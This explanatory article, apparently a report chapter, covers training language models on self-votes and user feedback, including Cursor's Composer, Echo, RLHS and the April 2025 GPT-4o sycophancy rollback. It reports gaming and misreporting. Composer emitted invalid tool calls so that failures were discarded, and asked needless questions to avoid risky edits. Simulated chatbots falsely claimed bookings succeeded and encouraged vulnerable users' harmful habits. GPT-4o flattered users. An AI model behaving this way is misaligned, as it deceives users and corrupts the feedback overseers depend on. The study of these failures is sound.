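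Stability depended on the number of training problems. In runs of equal length, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. This helps explain why test-time training appears to work so well, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on such a small set, a model soon gives the same answer to a problem every time. Once all its samples agree, they all get the same reward, and training no longer changes the weights.

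Ding explains the effect of size with a model in which each problem has its own parameter and all the problems share one more, which might represent a slight preference for a particular number. With *N* problems, each private parameter gets only 1/*N* of the training, so the answers take longer to settle as *N* grows. The shared parameter is trained on every problem, so its drift doesn't slow down. While most votes are still close, a small chance bias can tip some of them, and those votes then strengthen the bias. With more problems, the votes stay close for longer, which gives the bias more time to take over. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, Ding's forecasts from the start of training were poorly calibrated, so developers can't yet use the theory to work out how many problems are safe.

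A deployed model receives far more than 512 different questions, so training it continuously on its own votes would put it in the range where these small models collapsed, unless the developer worked in small batches or discarded the changes after each batch. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so larger models might train for longer before collapsing.

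### Repairs that need the truth and repairs that don't

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse by leaving them out of training. Performance then stabilised, which suggests that they do. But identifying the wrong labels requires the right answers, which are outside feedback. Stopping training at the peak also requires outside feedback, though Shafayat and colleagues did it with right answers to only 1% of their problems, about 170 answers.

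They also tried two fixes that need no correct answers to train on. One took all the labels from the original model's votes, so the labels couldn't change as the model trained. The other kept only the one-third of problems on which the model's answers agreed most. Both made training more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly separates the reward from the current model, and compares answers across different views of the data, such as a reworded question. But if a model misunderstands both wordings in the same way, its answers will still match.

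Wang and colleagues make training more cautious when the vote is close, and match or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. This reduces the damage from unlucky samples but doesn't correct a wrong answer that the model favours. Other methods reward rare answers to keep the model from settling on one too soon. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows that such a bonus can keep the right answer among the samples, but also proves that exploration that treats all answers alike can't change their ranking. In the paper's main test, the model became more likely to get a problem right at least once in 32 attempts but less likely to get it right on a single attempt, which is useful only if something can later pick out the right answer.

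Running code can sometimes help determine which answer is picked. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second model turns each solution into a short Python program and compares the program's output with the solution's answer. Solutions that pass this check get extra votes. Suppose six of ten solutions share a wrong answer, four are right, and the only solutions that pass are three of the right ones. If each verified solution counts as five votes, the right answer wins by 16 to 6.

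On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy to 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for ordinary voting and 7.7% before training. The gain on the easier MATH-500 was only 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs. The checking model can also misread the question and write a program that correctly solves a different problem.

### How self-correction changed

Many researchers also hoped that a model could reread an answer and fix it without further training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this usually lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review, and Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

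Earlier studies reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop retrying. Under that rule, the model retries only wrong answers, which would raise the score even of someone who was guessing.

The general claim in the 2023 title no longer holds. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues asked newer models to review their answers without tools or outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. Review removed an average of 66% of the errors, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of these cases, compared with up to 13.25% on broader reasoning and knowledge tests.

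The benefit was larger on tasks that two other models had rated as easier to verify, and close to zero or negative on tasks such as recommending a film. In a word-association game with no clear right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue about 99% of the time and did slightly worse. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether using the same computation for several fresh attempts would have helped as much, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone.

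Developers now also train models to check their own work. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that use reinforcement learning to teach models to correct their own answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model that looks for flaws in its own proofs and fixes them before answering. Its developers trained a separate verifier, then added a second layer of checking to catch cases where the verifier reported flaws that didn't exist. After release, a model trained this way can check its work without feedback, but its skill at checking stays the same because its weights no longer change.

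He and colleagues show that a model's own checks can also work as a training reward when checking is easy enough. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether the result was right. A model already good at following instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A less polished version of the same model learned with one wording of the checking instructions but failed with another.

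### What a model can check before the outcome arrives

Self-checking works when things the model can read or compute settle the answer. Most real tasks are only partly like that.

| Task | What a check can settle now | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Computer program | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what users will do |
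| Notice period, lease attached | Whether the answer matches the clause | Whether the landlord accepts the notice |
| Notice period, no lease | Very little | The right number of days |
| Loan refusal | Whether the lender followed its own rules | Whether the applicant would have repaid |
| Film recommendation | Whether the film fits the request | Whether the viewer enjoys it |

Even the strongest checks have gaps. In Vaid's experiments with the faulty test, only wrong programs passed. But in the first two rows, people can narrow the gap by writing better statements and tests, and the model can then practise against them any number of times. The loan and the film each depend on an event that no amount of checking will reveal before it happens.

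Training on a majority vote could do real harm for advice of this kind. Suppose the tenant's chatbot drafts 64 replies to a question about notice without having seen the lease. Fifty-eight say thirty days and six ask to see the lease. Training would reward the 58, so the chatbot would gradually stop asking to see the lease.

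## Cursor's coding models, retrained on what users do

A model that trains on its own votes gets no new information from outside. A company with many users can add some by turning their reactions to what the model does into rewards. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described doing this with two models. Tab suggests small edits while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that takes a request, such as adding a login page, and edits the code itself. Users' reactions changed both models' weights within hours.

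SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor published its own results for Tab and Composer, given below, without sample sizes or margins of error.

### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Tab predicts an edit whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 the model handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

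Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate small model for this. It calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the editor showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train Tab itself when to suggest nothing.

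Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The average reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.05, so it is worth showing. One with a 20% chance has an average reward of −0.05, so it is better not to show it. The same approach works for any threshold *c*, with a reward of 1 − *c* for acceptance and −*c* for rejection. If Cursor decided that interruptions were worse than it had thought, it could use 0.6 and −0.4, which would raise the threshold to 40%. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

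A user who ignores a suggestion may have been typing too fast to notice it, rather than disliking it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, using data on clicks, copies and skips. They point out that such data never show for certain that a user disliked a response, and that some responses are more likely than others to get a reaction. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of code and 100 pieces of advice, and 80 of each are good. If users copy half of the good code but only 5% of the good advice, the company will count 40 copies of code and 4 of advice, although the two are equally good.

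### How a reaction changes the weights

Cursor uses a family of methods called policy gradients. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and here the policy is the Tab model. Write π(*a* | *s*, *w*) for the probability that a model with weights *w* takes action *a* in situation *s*, R(*s*, *a*) for the reward, and J(*w*) for the average reward. The symbol ∇, the gradient, stands for a list with one number per weight, showing how fast a quantity rises as that weight rises. The policy gradient theorem then states that

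∇J(*w*) = the average of R(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, *w*),

over situations *s* that come up and actions *a* that the current model takes in them.

In words, for each action the model took, training computes the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. It multiplies this change by the reward, so an accepted suggestion becomes more likely and a rejected one less likely. Because of the logarithm, this change is also divided by the action's probability, so rare actions get a larger change each time they occur, which makes up for how seldom they occur.

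Silence gets a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the average. Tab learns indirectly to stay silent. When a rejected suggestion becomes less likely, other actions, including silence, must become more likely because the probabilities add up to 1.

The method also needs some randomness, because a model that always did the same thing would produce nothing to compare. If Tab almost never made a suggestion in some situation, it would learn as little about that situation as the lender did about the applicants it refused.

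### Why old data can mislead

The formula works only if the actions come from the version of the model being updated. Suppose Tab has two possible suggestions, A and B, for a common situation. Users accept A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, so the average rewards are 0.15 and 0.35. An earlier version of Tab showed A nine times out of ten, while the current version shows each half the time.

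| Source of 100 showings | Total reward for A | Total reward for B | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 | 50 × 0.35 = 17.5 | B |
| Earlier version | 90 × 0.15 = 13.5 | 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 | A |

The old data would push the current model towards the worse suggestion because the old model showed it so often. A developer could correct for this by counting each old showing of B five times and each old showing of A about 0.56 times. But the estimate for B would then depend on only ten showings, so it would be much noisier.

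On-policy data, which come from the version being updated, avoid the problem. But every update makes the existing data out of date, and the only way to get more is to release the new version and see how users respond. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Jackson and colleagues write that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

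The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both versions had the same opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 75. They would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject about 54. The main benefit therefore seems to be fewer interruptions.

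### Composer's five-hour cycle

Pressing Tab is a clear response to one small suggestion. Composer may read many files, run commands and make several changes, after which the user may complain, make a new request or not respond.

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Developers can imitate a user's computer fairly well, but imitating the user is much harder. Even the simulated computer is imperfect, and in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. Training on live use avoids both problems.

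Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how this worked in March 2026:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning calculates a change to all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs regression tests, which check whether the new version has become worse at things the old one could do.
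5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data are on-policy. Users' reactions are still a noisy guide to quality, and each update needs a large batch of them to improve the model.

One of the regression tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions with the product. Such a test is useful only while its answers stay out of the training data. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, and the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) left the test out of its published comparison.

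Cursor also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The company can use such tests to choose between versions, and they also separate the effect of new weights from other changes. This matters because, as Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness*, Cursor keeps revising the software around its models too. For Composer 1.5, live training had these effects:

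| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the time users wait) | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give the starting rates. If these are relative changes and 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, the rate would have fallen to about 9.7%, or roughly three fewer users per thousand. Changes this small take a lot of data to detect. If 80% of edits originally stayed in the code, a 2.28% relative increase would bring the figure to 81.8%, and a good chance of detecting the difference would take about 7,000 edits from each version. Cursor has enough users to collect that many easily, but a small company might not.

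### Invalid tool calls that cost nothing

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and a tool call fails if the model writes it incorrectly. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained invalid calls. Composer then started producing invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A discarded example adds nothing to the update, so it effectively counts as 0. Training therefore makes real attempts at such tasks less likely and invalid calls more likely, just as it made silence more likely for Tab. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but the updates could produce this behaviour without the model planning it.

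The zero was intentional for Tab, since the programmer can keep typing when no suggestion appears, but it was an accident for Composer, whose user was still waiting for the work.

Discarding failures also inflates the apparent success rate. Suppose Composer completes 70 of 100 tasks, and invalid calls remove 20 of the 30 failures from the data. The success rate then appears to be 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, though users have gained nothing. Patients who skip a questionnaire when they feel worse create the same kind of bias, but with Composer, training also widened the gap between apparent and actual success.

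Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also gets −1, a real attempt with an average reward of −0.4 becomes the better choice again.

### Questions in place of edits

The other problem was that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. This problem was harder to fix because asking a question was sometimes the right thing to do.

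A good agent asks questions when a request is ambiguous, just as the tenant's chatbot should have asked to see the lease, so Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions. The reward needed to encourage asking up to a point and discourage it beyond that. Because of a quirk in Cursor's formula, the reward never discouraged asking, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, though they don't give the new formula.

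This kind of reward hacking can improve one of the measures in the A/B test, the share of edits that users keep. Suppose Composer gets 60 easy requests and 40 risky ones, and users keep 95% of its edits on the easy ones and 50% on the risky ones. If it attempts everything, users keep 57 + 20 = 77 of its 100 edits. If it only asks questions about the risky ones, users keep 57 of 60 edits, or 95%, but they have 20 fewer useful edits. Cursor's A/B results don't include the editing rate, so the 2.28% increase is hard to interpret by itself. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence against this explanation, because users who wanted code and got questions would presumably have complained.

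With frequent releases, Cursor could also miss a gradual decline if it compared each version only with the one before. If each version edited 0.5% less often than the last, the difference might look like chance. But with a release every five hours, the editing rate would fall by about half over the 144 releases in 30 days.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also makes it harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who want to get something done are less forgiving, so their reactions help the company find the flaw. This is plausible for failures that users notice and that affect the company's measurements. But Cursor discovered the excess questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour, while the reward still favoured them.

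They also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but in both of these cases the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users may also approve of answers that are bad for them, as OpenAI found when it used their approval to train ChatGPT.

### Bugs that appear months later

Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but some of the most important consequences of a code change take much longer to appear. Suppose Composer writes a function that calculates monthly bills and gets the amount wrong only when a customer cancels halfway through a month. The programmer tries a few ordinary cases and keeps the code, so it counts as an edit that stayed. By the time a customer complains four months later and a different programmer fixes the function, Composer's training has already rewarded the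 faulty code.

Even if Cursor learned of the bug, it couldn't easily use it in the same training cycle. At one release every five hours, Cursor could have released 576 newer versions since the one that wrote the function, so the example would be far from on-policy. Cursor could still turn the bug into a regression test or a practice problem, but it would first have to trace the wrong bill to that function, and the function to Composer.

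Better records of what happens to code would help. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* introduces Rollouts, a Cursor tool from September 2026 that follows a code change from proposal into live use, flags anything the change breaks and tries to fix it. In principle, Rollouts could reveal some failures that appear after the programmer has moved on. Cursor's account of Composer's live training is six months older and mentions no such signal.

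Even without hidden bugs, feedback will probably become rarer as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return to an agent only every few hours or less often. They also expect the feedback to be "crisper", because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. In March they were adapting their training to this kind of feedback.

Suppose a programmer now reacts to six edits an hour but later reviews one finished task every four hours. Over an eight-hour day, the number of reactions would fall from 48 to two. Each reaction would cover hundreds of steps, and Cursor would have to work out which steps mattered. The same problem arose with the forecasting agent, which received one score for 75 forecasts. Because a four-hour task takes up most of a five-hour release cycle, some tasks would start with one version of the model and finish after Cursor had released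 the next.

Feedback on a single step can make attribution easier. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* presents a version of Composer that is better at sustained work on long tasks. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor added written feedback to the rewards during simulated training. If the model made a wrong tool call, the developers put a hint about better calls into its context, then used the correct output to teach the model. This corrects a specific step, whereas a low score for a long task would leave it unclear which step was wrong. But it works only if someone or something recognises the mistake during training, and in the billing example nobody recognised it for four months.

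Cursor's later reports emphasise constructed tasks. Grok 4.5 did learn from user behaviour, since its training data included trillions of tokens about how people and agents work in Cursor. But its reinforcement learning, as Cursor describes it, used difficult problems in environments built by large groups of AI agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* also describes training on a range of agent tasks, and neither the Grok 4.5 nor the Grok 4.6 announcement mentions updates from live use every few hours. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. It is therefore unclear whether the five-hour cycle has carried over to these larger models.

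### Learning from what users write next

Other companies also use people's reactions, though not always by training on customers' work. Cognition, which makes the competing editor Windsurf, developed a bug-finding agent called SWE-check with the company Applied Compute. Cognition looked at how long its own staff waited before switching away from early versions, and according to Applied Compute, the reward then included a penalty for slowness based on these waiting times. Applied Compute also says that the training used public code and no code from Windsurf's customers. People studied the reactions and rewrote the reward, so a consequence could affect the weights only after a developer had noticed it. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes giving a small group of users early access to a later model and collecting their feedback to adjust the model's behaviour.

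The Chinese company Tencent trained a code-completion model on what programmers eventually wrote. In *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the system records the code just before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. It then tracks the code between those two pieces until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The code there at that point becomes the training target. Another model trims it to a length a person could check in a few seconds, and further checks filter out unsuitable examples.

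The code a programmer goes on to write provides more information than a rejection does. If Tab suggests `total = price` and the programmer ignores it, a reward of −0.25 doesn't show what would have been better. If the programmer then types `total = price * quantity`, Echo can train the model to suggest that. Similarly, a correction gives the bank's agent more information than a verdict does. Echo can also train the model on cases where it suggested nothing, because the programmer writes the code anyway, whereas the lender gets no comparable information about the applicants it refuses.

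Users' acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues also report that the model improved for users outside the company and kept improving as they added data. As with Cursor, these are the developer's own results. Dong and colleagues call the code that programmers leave behind "irrefutable ground truth". That is too strong, because a programmer can open another file while the code still has a bug, and the model will then learn to suggest the bug.

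Chatbots have no code to compare, but their users often write follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses these messages as feedback without converting them into a score. Suppose a user asks for a summary, gets five paragraphs and replies "I only wanted two sentences". The method compares the model's original behaviour with how the same model would have behaved if it had known about the reply, and trains it towards the second. In tests on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, this made models better at following instructions without reducing their other abilities.

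The method depends on users noticing the problem during the conversation, so it would help with the long summary but not with the tenant's notice period.

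## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Programmers who use Cursor can often tell within an hour whether an edit works, but people who ask ChatGPT about quarrels, business ideas or their health may need months to find out whether its advice was good. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' immediate reactions, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong or bad for them.

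### Five days in April

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out that same week, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 with more technical detail.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

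OpenAI writes that, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example it credits to Bloomberg. Someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

### Several changes at once

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on how much each signal counts. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

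OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so probably amplified the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly. In its first account, OpenAI said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also said there that it already used feedback clicks in training, so the new element in April was apparently the extra reward signal.

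Changes that each look harmless can do harm when combined. Suppose a candid response scores 0.20 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.15 points in favour of the flattering one. Either change alone leaves the candid response 0.05 points ahead, but both together put the flattering response 0.10 points ahead, so training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI hasn't published the real figures, so outsiders can't work out how much the clicks contributed.

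### Why the tests didn't stop the release

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

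The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI uses such tests to compare clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had just trained the update to earn more thumbs-up clicks, so the update was likely to do well in a test that counted those clicks, even if its advice had got worse.

After the release, users' complaints helped OpenAI find the problem. Users could see the flattery in their conversations, but they couldn't yet see the consequences of the advice.

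### Rating advice before the results are in

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot whether to put £5,000 into a food stall. Thirty of the stalls would each make a £5,000 profit, and the other 70 would lose the whole investment. The chatbot can either encourage everyone or point out the weaknesses in each plan. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume its answer affects people with good and bad plans equally.

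| | Encouraging answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like the answer that day | 90 | 60 |
| Users who open a stall | 80 | 20 |
| Stalls that succeed | 24 | 6 |
| Stalls that fail | 56 | 14 |
| Combined result | −£160,000 | −£40,000 |

The encouraging answer wins by 90 to 60 when users rate it on the day of the conversation. If they instead rated it a year later, and only those who had lost money disapproved, the candid answer would win by 86 to 44. Training on the same-day ratings would make the chatbot more encouraging and cost its users £120,000 for every 100 questions.

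Even the later ratings would not show that the candid answer puts off 18 more people whose stalls would have succeeded. Those people never find out that they would have succeeded, just as the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference mathematically. In simplified form, let *a* be what the user decides to do, *s* the true state of the world, and U(*s*, *a*) how well things turn out for the user. Then

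immediate rating = the average of U(*s*, *a*), with *s* drawn from what the user believes after the conversation,

rating in hindsight = the average of U(*s*, *a*), with *s* drawn from a source that the chatbot's answer can't influence.

A chatbot can raise a user's immediate rating by helping them make a better decision or by making them too optimistic, but only a better decision can raise the rating they give in hindsight. Training on immediate ratings therefore encourages reward hacking, even if every user rates honestly.

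### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot can read a table listing the price and eight features of three products. The shopper can't see the features and has to ask, for instance, whether a television has 8K resolution. A shopper who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,875 for a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,500 gives 0.8.

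The researchers trained small models in two ways. In one, a rater compared two conversations using only what the shopper knew when deciding. In the other, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television turned out to have 8K. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the raters and the outcomes, so the training used no human ratings.

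Training on immediate ratings raised the average rating of one model, Llama-2-7B, to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has a utility below 0, so at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something unsuitable. Training with hindsight produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings wrongly described two televisions as having 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight correctly reported that none did.

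The damage also depended on the training method. Utility fell to −0.71 when the model kept producing new answers and a learned reward scored them, but only to −0.51 when it trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Fresh data from the current model helped Cursor, but it can make things worse if the reward is wrong.

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to use the two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, in the shop. After deciding what to buy, participants rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

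| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by only 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.14, while the second ratings differ by more than a point. An A/B test of this size that used only the first ratings would have given no reason to prefer the second model, although that model was much better for users. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but only in a setting where one fact determines whether the advice was good and the experimenters can reveal it immediately.

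RLHS also doesn't give the model any real consequences to learn from. Even when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which it did less accurately, utility rose to 0.12, because the model was no longer rewarded for misleading the shopper. But if the simulator wrongly assumed that the tenant's lease required thirty days' notice, the rater would approve of the wrong advice.

### Flattery aimed at the users who reward it

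Before the GPT-4o update, some researchers had warned about training on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the failure, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

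In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to approve of harmful habits. At first every user rewarded approval, and the model learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward approval. Their descriptions contained clues, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving sensible advice to nearly everyone else.

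Suppose that, of 100 users, two approve only of encouragement and 98 approve only of sensible advice. A model that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98 thumbs-up. If it encourages the two and gives the rest sensible advice, it gets all 100, so training pushes it towards doing that whenever it can tell the two groups apart.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

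The simulated users may be easier to influence than most real ones, and the models are now old, although larger models with up to 27 billion weights behaved similarly. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how common such targeting is in real products. But a chatbot that remembers its users could have the clues it needs to target them. Paid raters are harder to single out because the model usually has no information about them.

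### Can developers build better signals?

Developers can still use feedback from users. They can ask later, ask different questions, or give users' answers less influence. In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and take expert testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

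Liang and colleagues' results support asking later, and they also calculate how much a rater could miss by stopping too soon. Suppose each month's result for the user is between 0 and 1, and each month counts 90% as much as the one before. If raters see the results up to month *N*, the rest can change a comparison between two chatbots by at most

0.9^(*N*+1) / (1 − 0.9).

On a scale with a maximum of 10, this is 9 if they see only the starting month, about 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years. The tenant's lost rent would appear within a couple of months, but the effects of career advice might take years to appear.

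Long-term satisfaction can also reward flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. But participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so a company that measured only how often people came back would count this as a success. Users may miss the harm too, because someone who never apologises may never learn that the friendship could have recovered.

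Asking users a different question can help without delay. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They enjoyed an agreeable version more but felt they learned more from one that challenged them. Training on answers to "Did you enjoy this?" could therefore produce a different chatbot from training on answers to "Did you learn anything?"

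How much ratings favour agreeable responses also depends on who gives them and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between responses. In one, Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the response they prefer, the winning response was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. In another, Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

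These preferences are fairly weak, and agreement is often appropriate because the user is right. But even a weak preference can matter in training. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable of two responses won about 59% of the time, and a model trained hard to win could learn to be agreeable much more often than that.

Replacing human graders with AI doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead an AI grader to reward agreement. They then trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down.

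Experts can sometimes judge advice without waiting for its results. A doctor can reject affirmations celebrating hunger without following a patient for months. But experts can read only a tiny share of a chatbot's conversations. OpenAI's testers also had only a vague sense that something was off, while the A/B test produced numbers. Requiring the company to resolve testers' doubts before a release seems sensible, though it will delay some harmless updates.

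### Sycophancy in later models

Sycophancy was still common in 2026. Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 models and people answered the same requests for advice. According to Lee, the people told the asker they were right 39% of the time, and the models did so about 49 percentage points more often.

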